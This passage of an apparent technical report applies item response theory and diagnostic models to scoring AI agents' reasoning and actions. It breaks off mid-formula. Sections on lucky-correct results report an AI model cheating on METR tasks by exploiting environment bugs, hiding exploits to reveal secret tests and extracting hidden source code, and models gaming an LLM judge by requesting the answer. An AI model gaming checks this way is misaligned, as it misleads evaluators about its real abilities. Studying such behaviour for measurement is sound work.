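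In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 had a higher error rate after misreading a situation than after reading it correctly. This looks like local dependence but doesn't prove it, because some situations may be harder both to read and to act on. If so, a psychometric model that gives each situation its own difficulties for reading and acting would explain part of the gap.

An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would ignore the process mark when interpreting the action and use the overall rates of correct action, 0.87 with the skill and 0.44 without it. The table shows the resulting probabilities that the agent has the skill.

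| Marks | Joint model | Independence assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Right process, wrong action | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Lucky-correct | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Both wrong | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The error comes from counting some of the evidence twice. A right process multiplies the odds that the agent has the skill by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A right action after it should then multiply them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Assuming independence makes the second factor 0.87/0.44, or about 2. This is too high because skilled agents' higher rate of correct actions is partly due to their better process, which the first factor already counts.

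The difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is small, but errors accumulate over tasks and are larger for failures. When both marks are wrong, the odds against the agent having the skill are 12 to 1 in the joint model and 34 to 1 under independence. If an agent gets both marks right on one task and both wrong on another, the probability that it has the skill is 0.36 in the joint model and 0.21 under independence.

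Psychometricians often check local independence with Yen's Q3. They subtract the model's predicted probability from each mark and check whether the differences for two items are correlated. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports almost no correlation between separate questions on standard benchmarks. The average was 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, and 0.002 on GSM8K, a test of school maths. After an adjustment, only 1% of question pairs on HellaSwag and 0.2% on GSM8K exceeded 0.20, a common warning level.

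That result is little evidence about two marks on the same task. In the worked example, the correlation would be about 0.20 if the analyst knew which agents had the skill, so a check with that warning level might barely detect it. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which presents a method for scoring open-ended answers on several criteria, lists this kind of dependence as a limitation and leaves the Q3 check for later work.

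*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) also applies IRT to several marks on one output. Its rubrics can include reasoning steps as well as required content, so a single scale may cover both process and outcome. The method assumes local independence, but it estimates a separate quality for each response instead of one ability for each AI model. Anything that raises all the marks on a response therefore counts as part of that response's quality, which should leave less unexplained dependence between the marks.

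Yazdani and colleagues tested their model by hiding one mark and predicting it from the others on the same response. They measured how often a response that met the criterion got a higher prediction than one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. The IRT model and a simple average of the other marks both scored 65.8%. When they pooled all the criteria, the IRT model scored 79.5% and the average scored 69.3%. But a prediction from only the prompt and the criterion's text scored 74.1%. Much of the IRT model's advantage therefore came from accounting for how hard each criterion was, rather than from better use of the pattern of marks.

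### Separate abilities and shared tasks

The simplest way to cover both marks with IRT is to give each agent two abilities, one for process and one for action. Each mark follows its own Rasch formula, and the analyst estimates how strongly the two abilities correlate across agents. This two-dimensional model can describe an agent that reads well but chooses badly, and it can explain why good readers tend to choose well. But it still assumes local independence once both abilities are known, so it can't explain why the same agent acts worse on the tasks it misreads.

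Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, use this structure for language models, with the length of the written reasoning in place of a process mark. A model's ability θ determines its chance of a correct answer. Its "speed" τ determines how much it writes:

log(length) = ω − φτ + random variation

Here ω is higher for questions that take more reasoning, φ measures how much speed affects length on that question, and ρ is the correlation between the two traits across models. The researchers tested more than 80 open models on four sets of maths problems. In every set, the more able models had lower speed, meaning they wrote more. The joint model predicted answers to new questions better than ordinary IRT did, and its rankings were more consistent across the four sets.

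Length improves the ability estimate by shifting its starting point. If ρ were −0.7, a model whose speed was one standard deviation below average would start with an expected ability 0.7 standard deviations above average, before any answers were scored. This is useful on a short test but can be unfair to a concise model, which gets a lower ability estimate than a wordy one with the same answers. Greater length also doesn't always mean better work, as with the agent that took 100 steps on a one-line fix.

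*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) comes closer to measuring the quality of the process. It reports two sets of questions for each scientific domain, one on the facts a task requires and one on the inferences. Separate IRT models estimate a knowledge ability and a reasoning ability from the answers, and a second model uses both to predict whether an agent succeeds at the full task. In the best-fitting version, the effect of each ability varied with the environment and the scope of the task, which is evidence against combining them with fixed weights. But only three language models answered the questions, which is very few for estimating each question's difficulty and slope. The questions are also separate from the agents' runs, so the abilities describe what a model can usually do, not whether its reasoning failed on a particular attempt.

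School tests often have several questions about one reading passage, and psychometricians call such a group of questions a testlet. According to *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, analysts who ignore the shared passage overestimate the precision of their ability estimates and the reliability of the test, and their estimates of item difficulty are biased.

One remedy is to treat the whole bundle as a single item with several possible scores, as the partial-credit models did for the two marks on a task. Another is to add a term γ for each combination of agent and task. The same γ goes into the formula for each mark:

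P(mark is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability + γ − difficulty)))

Suppose an agent would have a 50% chance of earning each mark without this term, and γ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. On tasks that suit the agent (γ = 1), its chance of each mark rises to 73%, and on the others it falls to 27%. It then earns both marks on 30% of tasks, compared with 25% if the marks were independent.

A shared term works well when something about the task affects reading and acting alike, such as an unfamiliar record format. It is less suitable when the process itself changes the action, because γ moves both marks in the same direction by the same amount. It could not represent the careful agent that issues the wrong refund because it follows a rule it misread. Two marks per task also provide little evidence about the size of γ, but several probes per task would provide more.

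### From a strict sequence to a tree

Wenchao Ma and Jimmy de la Torre's sequential G-DINA model (2016) uses the order of the steps. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* describes its main change to the Q-matrix, which is to give each step its own row. In a refund task, the process step could require reading and the action step could require choosing. If S₁ is the probability of passing the process step and S₂ is the probability of then passing the action step, the possible scores have probabilities

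P(0) = 1 − S₁

P(1) = S₁ × (1 − S₂)

P(2) = S₁ × S₂

*On the Sequential Hierarchical Cognitive Diagnostic Model* explains that a test-taker who fails the first step scores 0 whatever happens next. That is reasonable for the earlier arithmetic problem, but a strictly sequential model gives an agent that reaches the right result by luck the same score as one that gets both the reasoning and the result wrong.

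In the worked example, this loses little information if the only aim is to diagnose the skill. An agent that scores 0 has a 0.11 probability of having the skill, while the full joint model gives 0.16 for a lucky-correct result and 0.08 when both marks are wrong. Much more is lost when the aim is to predict outcomes. Agents without the skill issue the right refund 44% of the time, but only 12% of their attempts earn the top score, so a shop that treated the share of top scores as its success rate would expect far more failures than it gets. Putting the action first would create a similar problem, because a right process followed by a wrong action would then have no score of its own.

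Item response trees solve this by adding a second step after either result of the first. *An Overview of Item Response Tree (IRTree) Models* (2025), a set of training slides from NCME, an American association for educational measurement, includes a tree for students who change their answers. The first node, or branching point, is whether the initial answer was right. Right and wrong initial answers lead to separate second nodes, each of which branches into a right or wrong final answer. Replacing the initial answer with the process mark and the final answer with the action mark gives a tree that covers all four combinations of process and action marks. The last two columns use the probabilities from the worked example.

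| Result | Process | Action after a wrong process | Action after a right process | Probability with the skill | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | not reached | 1 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Right process, wrong action | 1 | not reached | 0 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Lucky-correct | 0 | 1 | not reached | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 0 | not reached | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The probability of each path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along its branches, so the tree is another form of the joint model from the start of this section. The analyst treats each node as an item that some agents never reached. In the usual IRT version, each node has its own continuous ability.

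*A diagnostic tree model for polytomous responses with multiple strategies* (Ma, 2019) provides a version with discrete skills. The model's software manual, Ma's *DTM*, requires a table linking each observed response to the nodes, much like the middle columns above. An analyst could therefore try the approach on agents without writing a new program, but nobody appears to have done so with process and outcome marks.

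Separate nodes can also tell "choosing only" from "neither", which the earlier DINA example could not. In a tree, the action after a right process might require only choosing, since the process mark already shows that the agent read the situation correctly this time. Suppose the agent then issues the right refund 90% of the time with the choosing skill and 30% of the time without it. With four equally common profiles and the earlier error rates for reading, a right process followed by a wrong refund gives these posteriors:

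| Profile | Right process | Wrong action after it | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Reading only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Choosing only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

"Neither" is now seven times as likely as "choosing only". Telling the two apart depends on cases where an agent without the reading skill happened to read correctly. It also assumes that a correct process mark covers every fact needed for the decision.

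The tree needs more data than a model that assumes independence. It has six probabilities instead of four for a task with one skill, and few responses reach some nodes. GPT-6.1 misread about 6% of situations in Li and colleagues' study, so 100 tasks would give only about six observations of how it acts after a misreading. Weaker agents provide more of these observations, but strong agents may recover from their mistakes differently.

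Two tasks with two marks each are too few to test for one skill if the marks within a task can depend on each other. Four separate items would be enough under Gu and Xu's conditions, but here each task counts as a single item with four possible results. The model has 13 unknowns: six probabilities for each task and the share of agents that have the skill. The results form a four-by-four table with 15 independent entries, but with only two kinds of agent the table can vary in just 11 independent ways, so many sets of values would fit it equally well. A third task solves the problem, provided that agents with and without the skill have different probabilities of the four results on every task.

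A good fit doesn't show that the process led to the action, because a tree that starts with the action and then branches to the process mark can produce the same four probabilities. In the one-skill example, both trees fit the marks exactly, though the second would better describe an agent that chooses first and writes a justification afterwards. Response trees also usually assume that everyone follows the same sequence, a limitation that NCME notes for survey responses. That assumption is doubtful when some systems write out their reasoning and others, like most of those Li and colleagues tested, choose an action without writing anything.

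An evaluator could get the missing evidence about direction by correcting the agent's misreading before it acts and checking whether the action changes. If the action rarely changes, the link between the marks probably comes from something else that affects both.

### Process data in human tests

Tests of human ability usually record how well people perform, not the process they use. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* gives guessing as an example of a process that can invalidate a result, and treats response time as the natural kind of data for studying processes. Computerized tests also record test-takers' actions.

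*Incorporating Process Information Into Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (Rajeb, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics*) combines four kinds of data in one diagnostic model: whether each answer is right, how long it took, and the similarity and efficiency of the sequence of actions. In simulations and an analysis of real test data, the extra data helped the model classify test-takers' skills more accurately. *AgentLens* uses comparable measures of action sequences for coding agents.

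Programming exercises are closer to the work of coding agents. College students can often resubmit a program until it passes the tests, so the final result is the same for someone who solved the problem at once and someone who needed 20 attempts. Researchers have proposed a diagnostic model for such exercises that includes time spent and number of attempts as covariates (extra variables that help explain the results). An evaluator could likewise include an agent's running time and number of test runs.

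Process data can also have local dependence. A hard reading passage that makes a student miss several questions may also slow the student down on all of them. *Joint Testlet Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Paired Local Item Dependence* addresses this with shared effects for both accuracy and time. *Joint Modeling Of Responses, Response Time, and Answer Changes in Testlet-based Assessment* adds data on answer changes. A similar model for agents could cover a long customer conversation in which one confusing record affects several probes, actions and delays.

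The models use this information to estimate the same skills more precisely, but most of the measures are not process marks in the sense used here. A long response time may come from careful work or from confusion, and neither a long time nor many attempts shows that a particular inference was wrong.

### Using coding trajectories to predict pass rates

Work on AI agents has used process data in a similar way. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, use the trajectories of earlier coding agents to reduce the cost of testing a new one. Their method, PTA-IRT, estimates an agent's pass rate on a whole benchmark after running it on a small share of the tasks. It starts with a four-parameter IRT model:

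P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the slope. The lowest possible pass rate, however weak the agent, is c, and the highest, however strong the agent, is d. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, an agent of ability 1 passes 68% of the time.

A language model summarizes each old trajectory under four headings: the goal of the task, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and the overall path it took. A neural network then turns the summary into small adjustments to a and b for that agent on that task. In the example above, lowering b by 0.5 would raise the predicted pass rate to 75%.

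A new agent has no trajectories for tasks it hasn't attempted, so the researchers train two linked predictors. The "teacher" uses the adjustments from the summaries. The "student" works without them but is trained to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. The program then sorts tasks into bands by their past pass rates and picks the most informative ones from each band. The new agent attempts only these tasks, and the student uses the results to estimate the agent's ability and predict how it would do on the rest.

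Duan and colleagues tested the method on four versions of SWE-bench, each time holding back a quarter of the AI models to treat as new agents. The table shows the results when these agents attempted 10% of the tasks. The error is the average gap between predicted and actual pass rates. Kendall's tau compares the predicted ranking with the true one. It is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated.

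| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Mean error | Kendall's tau | Best tau from an earlier IRT method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 35 | 0.045 | 0.836 | 0.731 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 70 | 0.043 | 0.872 | 0.855 |
| SWE-bench Full | 2,294 | 14 | 0.048 | 0.956 | 0.934 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 730 | 14 | 0.029 | 0.890 | 0.868 |
| Average | | | 0.041 | 0.888 | 0.847 |

An average tau of 0.888 means the method orders about 94% of model pairs correctly. Its ranking advantage is clear only on Lite. On Full and Pro, the gap between PTA-IRT and the best earlier method is equivalent to one pair on each benchmark, out of the 91 pairs that the 14 models form. The improvement in predicted pass rates is larger; the lowest average error among the earlier methods was 0.126.

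However, all the competing methods use IRT, and the main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, running the agent on a random tenth of the tasks and reporting its pass rate. On Full, that sample would have 229 tasks and, by sampling theory, an average error of at most 0.025, about half of PTA-IRT's 0.048. On the three smaller benchmarks, the average error of a random sample could be as high as 0.044 to 0.069, so PTA-IRT may well be worth the extra effort there.

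The trajectories also account for only part of the method's accuracy. When Duan and colleagues left them out of the step that selects tasks, the average error rose from 0.041 to 0.054. Without the teacher, the error rose to 0.068 and tau fell to 0.773. The error rose most, to 0.176, when they dropped the difficulty bands and took the most informative tasks overall. For predicting pass rates, a spread of easy and hard tasks helped more than information about how earlier agents worked.

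PTA-IRT doesn't score the process. When it estimates a new agent's ability from outcomes alone, two agents that pass the same selected tasks get the same estimate, even if one understood each bug and the other tried changes until the tests passed. The parameter c allows for success by chance, but it is a property of the task and doesn't vary with how an agent solved it.

The summaries can't simply replace process marks either. Duan and colleagues turned them into lists of numbers and measured the distance between summaries of different runs of the same task. The average distance was 0.143 between two passing runs, 0.163 between two failing runs and 0.158 between a passing and a failing run, so the summaries are a poor guide to whether a run succeeded. The language model that wrote them had instructions to describe actions without judging whether they were correct. To fit a joint model to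 these trajectories, someone would first have to mark the process in each run against a stated standard.

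## What do lucky correct results do to an estimate of ability?

A scoring model that estimates ability from outcomes alone counts a lucky correct result as full evidence of skill. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), for example, replaces a language model's average score with an IRT estimate that accounts for each question's difficulty and slope, but it still counts any correct answer as a success, however the language model reached it.

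Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks of difficulty 0 and passes 14, four of them by a shortcut. The Rasch model estimates its ability as log(14/6), or 0.85. An evaluator who knew about the shortcuts could instead count those four passes as failures, which gives log(10/10) = 0, or leave them out, which gives log(10/6) = 0.51. Counting them as successes assumes the agent would have passed without the shortcut, counting them as failures assumes it would have failed, and leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well on them as on the other 16.

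This choice can matter more than any other in an evaluation. METR (2026) faced it when testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. METR measures ability as a "50% time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time humans need for software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of solving.

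| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is well beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

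### Guessing as a property of the item

In most tests nobody knows which successes were lucky. The three-parameter IRT model, which Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, allows for luck by giving each item a guessing parameter c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the slope. An agent of very low ability passes with probability c. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes c as capturing "chance-level or knowledge-independent success".

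On an item with a slope of 1, a difficulty of 2 and no guessing, an agent of ability 3 passes 73% of the time and an agent of ability 0 passes 12% of the time, so a pass is about six times as likely from the stronger agent. If the guessing parameter c is 0.25, the agents pass 80% and 34% of the time, and a pass is only 2.4 times as likely from the stronger agent. A failure is 3.3 times as likely from the weaker agent in both cases. The guessing parameter therefore reduces the weight of passes in the ability estimate without changing the weight of failures.

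In DINA, a higher guessing parameter, g, also makes a success weaker evidence that the agent has the required skills. A correct mark multiplies the odds that it has them by (1 − s)/g, where s is the slip parameter. With s at 0.1, this factor is 4.5 when g is 0.2 but only 1.8 when g is 0.5.

Neither model identifies the lucky results. An agent that worked out the answer gets the same credit as one that guessed it.

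For language models, a guessing parameter improves predictions only slightly. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted IRT models to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions. The Rasch model correctly predicted whether a held-back answer was right 80.9% of the time. Adding slopes raised this to 81.6%, and adding guessing parameters raised it to 82.3%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared IRT models on eight benchmarks where a safe response counts as correct. Guessing parameters were worth the extra complexity on one benchmark by the AIC criterion and on none by the BIC criterion.

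These small gains do not show that luck is rare. The guessing parameter, c, is hard to estimate because the best evidence about it comes from agents much too weak for the item. Even a good estimate of c may not measure guessing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* warns that for language models c may reflect memorization, learned rules of thumb or habits in choosing answers.

A wrong answer key causes the opposite problem by making able models appear to slip. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates a maximum pass rate for each item to find such keys. Without that maximum, the item would appear harder or worse at separating strong models from weak ones.

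### The Rasch tradition's objection

Psychometricians who follow Rasch reject the guessing parameter, c. Wright and Stone (1999), in *Guessing*, a chapter of their textbook *Measurement Essentials*, argue that guessing is a behavior of people, not a property of items. Some people guess often and most rarely or never, so one number per item cannot describe them all. The parameter also lowers the ability estimates of people who don't guess. Suppose a test-taker who never guesses passes half the items of difficulty 0. With c set to 0.2, the model treats some of those passes as guesses and estimates the person's ability at −0.5 instead of 0.

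Wright and Stone also cite a study in which the estimates for 40% of the guessing parameters did not converge, even with 1,593 test-takers.

They would look for guessing in each person's pattern of answers instead. For an unexpected correct answer, their measure of surprise is

z² = (1 − P) / P = exp(difficulty − ability)

where P is the Rasch probability of a correct answer. In their example, a person answers the four easiest of 11 items correctly, gets the next five wrong and then gets the two hardest right. The full pattern gives an ability of 3.2, but it fits the model badly. Removing the two hardest items lowers the estimate to 1.7, and the remaining answers fit well.

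Their rule is to remove items with a difficulty above ability + log(m − 1), where m is the number of options. With five options and an ability of 3.2, the cutoff is 4.6. For items above the cutoff, the Rasch model gives the person a lower chance of success than random guessing would.

This method can detect luck only where success is surprising. If an agent of ability 1 gets lucky on a task of difficulty 0, z² is only 0.37, which doesn't suggest a problem. Unusual skill at one kind of work may also let an agent pass a task that most others fail. Wright and Stone accept that statistics alone cannot determine which estimate is more useful. A process mark gives separate evidence about each success, whether the task is easy or hard.

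### Guess and slip rates for JEV

When every attempt has both marks, an evaluator can calculate how often success follows a faulty process. In the results from Li and colleagues given earlier, JEV got both marks right in 66.0% of situations, only the reading right in 17.3%, only the action right in 10.4% and neither right in 6.4%. Its rates are

guess rate = 10.4 / (10.4 + 6.4) = 0.619

slip rate = 17.3 / (66.0 + 17.3) = 0.208

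These are rates against the observed reading mark, not fitted latent parameters like those in DINA.

JEV read every fact correctly in 83.3% of situations. That share was 86.4% (66.0 / 76.4) when it acted correctly and 73.0% (17.3 / 23.7) when it acted wrongly. An evaluator who sees only a correct action should therefore raise the probability of a fully correct reading only slightly, from 0.833 to 0.864. The table repeats the calculation for the six systems discussed earlier.

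| System | Guess rate | Slip rate | Read every fact correctly | Same, given a correct action | Same, given a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Eikos-27B | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| JEV | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Torchcast-27B | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Kev-9B | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

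If a test of a lasting skill had JEV's rates, it would need to be long. Each correct result would multiply the odds that an agent has the skill by 0.792/0.619, or 1.28. From even odds, reaching 95% confidence would take 12 correct results in a row, and an agent with the skill would manage that only 6% of the time. With the guessing parameter of 0.2 and slip parameter of 0.1 used earlier for probes, two correct results would be enough.

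### Correcting a pass rate for luck

If the guess and slip rates are known, an evaluator can work backwards from accuracy to the share of cases with the required skill. Call this mastery share m. Correct results come from cases with the skill and no slip, and from cases without the skill and a lucky guess:

accuracy = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g

Solving for m gives

m = (accuracy − g) / (1 − s − g)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For JEV, treating a correct reading as the skill, the result is (0.763 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.208 − 0.619) = 0.144 / 0.173, or 0.83. This only reproduces the known figure, because the rates came from the same data. The formula would be useful when an evaluator has process marks for a sample of attempts and only outcomes for the rest.

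With rates like JEV's, though, the correction greatly magnifies small errors, because dividing by 0.173 turns a one-point error in accuracy into an error of almost six points in m. A sample of 1,000 outcomes measures JEV's accuracy to within about 2.6 points, so m would be uncertain by about 15 points even if the guess and slip rates were exact. A one-point error in the slip rate would add nearly five points.

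Using another system's rates is worse. An evaluator who combined JEV's accuracy with Gemma's rates would infer a share of 57% instead of 83%. With Torchcast's rates, the inferred share would be 131%, which is impossible.

Sometimes no correction is possible. On the 300 coding situations mentioned earlier, JEV always chose the right action, although it answered only 85% of the probes correctly. Its actions therefore contain no information about whether it read the facts correctly. Its guess rate is 1 and its slip rate is 0, so the correction's denominator is 0.

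### Four sources of apparent luck

The simplest cause of lucky correct results is having too few answer options. A system that picks at random from four answers is right a quarter of the time, so *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets the floor for multiple-choice questions at one divided by the number of options. Offering more options or asking for an open answer lowers this floor. More tries also make a lucky success more likely. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each of 50 independent tries will succeed at least once 92% of the time.

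A habit of favouring one answer can also look like luck when there are few options. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted*, gave school maths problems to five models in late 2024. When the right answer was "true", the small model Gemma 7B chose it 98% of the time, although its reasoning was correct in only 57% of cases. When the right answer was "false", it chose correctly 10% of the time. Equal numbers of true and false answers would stop such a habit from raising the overall score.

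Random picking can't explain most of JEV's correct actions after a misreading. One household situation in Li and colleagues' study offered 31 possible actions, so if only one was acceptable, a random choice would be right 3% of the time.

Partial knowledge is a more likely explanation. Wright and Stone note that someone who can rule out three of five answers has a 50% chance of guessing correctly instead of 20%. Song and colleagues found a few cases where a model's calculation was slightly off but close enough for it to pick the right option. Instead of discounting these successes, an evaluator can record more detail by marking each probe separately or noting which wrong answer an agent chose. Fei and colleagues estimated ability using only the wrong options that models picked, and their ranking correlated at 0.94 with the one from the full data.

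Sometimes the agent has a valid method that the process standard does not recognize. Li and colleagues asked systems to name the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to its destination, in 644 household situations. GPT-6.1 gave the expected sub-goal in only 35% of situations but chose a correct action in 95%. If the sub-goal question were the process mark, at least 60% of the situations would count as lucky-correct. A more plausible explanation than luck is that GPT-6.1 doesn't plan in the steps the benchmark expects. In that case, the evaluator should widen the standard or use a model such as DINO that allows more than one route.

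The remaining source of lucky correct results is a weak checker. *Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 176 puzzles in which the player questions a judge, in this case GPT-4o, to discover the story behind a strange event. Some models asked for the solution and repeated it, and the judge accepted this as a correct guess. Others invented a new puzzle and answered that instead. Llama 3.1 8B got 15 of its 21 correct results in these two ways. No statistical adjustment can recover what it would have done under a proper check, so the evaluator has to fix the judge and run the puzzles again.

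A single guessing parameter would treat all four kinds of success as guesses. That is reasonable for random choice among a few options, but it would discount real knowledge in the second and third cases and hide a broken test in the fourth.

### Is luck unrelated to ability?

The three-parameter model assumes that c is the same for every agent, and DINA assumes that g is the same for every agent that lacks a required skill. Both assumptions are doubtful given the guess rates in the table. The three most accurate systems acted correctly after about 70% of their misreadings, compared with about 52% for the two least accurate. The difference may be partly because a strong system that gets one probe wrong usually gets the others right. The systems also misread different situations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

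Exploiting a checker can require skill. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A weak programming agent could not do either. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

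A guessing parameter, c, would not correct for success through an exploit that only strong agents can find. Suppose weak agents pass a task 5% of the time and strong agents pass it 90% of the time, mostly through such an exploit. The fitted model would have a low c, because c depends on how the weakest agents do, and a steep slope. The task would therefore appear to be an excellent measure of ability, and the strong agents would get full credit for a skill that is real but mostly not the one the task was meant to measure.

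Other flaws require no skill. In Dong and colleagues' puzzles, asking for the solution or switching the puzzle produced 71% of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, 23% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-4o. A model's tendency to commit violations also matters, since violations in Luo and colleagues' audit rose sharply in one generation of models and almost disappeared in the next. Ability alone therefore cannot predict this kind of luck.

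Fei and colleagues relax the assumption by letting a model rely more on fallback habits when a question is hard for its ability. They also give each model its own pattern of habits. Leaving this part out lowered the accuracy of their predictions only from 84.0% to 83.8%. In their formula, fallback behaviour can only decrease as ability rises, so it could not represent exploits that only strong agents can find. An analyst who has process marks could instead use the response tree from the previous section and estimate each agent's success after a faulty process as a separate trait.

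### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times separates chance from the other explanations. An agent with a 25% chance of passing by luck will pass all four of four runs only 0.4% of the time, while an agent that believes all refunds go to gift cards will pass Chen Silva's task every time. Evaluators should count how many runs pass, because giving credit for at least one pass increases the effect of luck. The agent with a 25% chance would earn that credit 68% of the time.

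Repeating each task also shows whether successes are concentrated on particular tasks. In Cao and colleagues' retail test, GPT-5 passed 79% of its attempts by the benchmark's own check. If every task had given it the same 79% chance, it would have passed all four attempts on 39% of tasks, but it did so on 58%.

JEV's lucky-correct results also seem mostly stable. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 of its decisions five days later, 96.3% were the same. Lucky-correct results make up 10.4% of the main data. If they were about as common in the repeated sample, most of them recurred, even if all of the 3.7% of decisions that changed were lucky-correct.

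Treating repeated runs as separate items in DINA would make a stable shortcut look like mastery. With a guessing parameter of 0.2 and a slip parameter of 0.1, each pass would multiply the odds of mastery by 4.5, so four passes would multiply them by about 410. Starting from even odds, the agent with the false belief about gift cards would get a 99.8% probability of having the skill. But the same belief produced every pass, so the four runs are not independent evidence. An analyst could instead score them as one item with five possible results, from zero passes to four.

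Some systems also return the same answer whenever they get the same input, so a random choice made once will recur in every run. Changing the order of the options would reveal such a choice. When an agent keeps passing despite a failed process mark, the evaluator still has to find out whether the agent has partial knowledge, a valid method or a shortcut.

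## How should tasks be designed so that the marks reveal skills?

More data can't separate skill profiles that always lead to the same marks, as the DINA example showed. The evaluator needs tasks on which different skill profiles lead to different marks, and a way to check that nothing else explains the difference.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an approach to test writing called evidence-centred design. The designer first states what the test should reveal about a person, then decides what evidence would show it and how to score that evidence, and finally writes tasks that produce it. An evaluator who starts from an existing benchmark has to guess which skills each task needs.

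### Writing items for one skill at a time

A customer-service agent needs at least three skills: reading records, applying rules and choosing the tool call (for example, the command that issues a refund). Each skill should be narrow enough that a failure suggests a particular repair. "Choosing the tool call" may be too broad, because an agent can pick the wrong tool, or pick the right one and enter the wrong payment method. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) treats picking the tool and entering its details as separate stages, and looks for the earliest stage at which a tool call goes wrong.

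To isolate one skill, the evaluator supplies whatever the other skills would have produced. A small test could use these seven kinds of item:

| Item | The agent receives | The agent must | Reading | Rules | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The order record | Say how the customer paid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The payment facts and the policy | Say where the refund may go | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | The approved refund and a list of tools | Make the call | 0 | 0 | 1 |
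| 4 | The order record and the policy | Say where the refund may go | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | The order record and an instruction to refund the original payment method | Make the call | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | The payment facts and the policy | Make the call | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | The order record and the policy | Make the call | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Items 1 to 6 meet Gu and Xu's three conditions for DINA. Each skill has an item that tests it alone, and each appears in three items. The skills also have different patterns across items 4 to 6, where reading is needed for items 4 and 5, rules for 4 and 6, and tool calls for 5 and 6. Item 7, the full task, isn't strictly needed to meet the conditions, but the evaluator presumably wants to predict performance on it.

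Without guesses or slips, an agent that lacks only the rules skill passes items 1, 3 and 5 and fails the rest. An agent that lacks only the reading skill passes items 2, 3 and 6. Each of the eight possible profiles produces a different set of marks.

A benchmark with only items like 1, 4 and 7, which are two kinds of probe and the full task, can sort the eight profiles into just four groups. For example, an agent that can apply rules and make tool calls but can't read records fails every item, as does an agent with no skills.

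Each item should involve a different customer. Otherwise one confusing record could affect several marks, and an agent that remembers earlier items could reuse an answer. The designer therefore needs many versions of each item. Test writers call features that change an item's difficulty "radicals" and features that shouldn't change it "incidentals". The number of orders in the record is probably a radical, and the customer's name is probably an incidental. Versions that differ only in incidentals are supposed to be interchangeable.

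An AI system may solve one task but fail another that needs the same skills, so task designers need to check for this. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) wrote ten versions of a fraction problem, changing one number at a time so that every version needed the same four skills. Three language models solved all ten, but GPT-4o mini solved only five.

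### Do the probes cover the decision?

An evaluator who attaches probes to a full task should first run the check from the refund example, in which Li and colleagues ask whether situations with the same correct probe answers share an acceptable action. To write this as a formula, let G(s) be the set of acceptable actions in situation s, and let S be a group of situations with the same correct probe answers. The probes are sufficient for that group if

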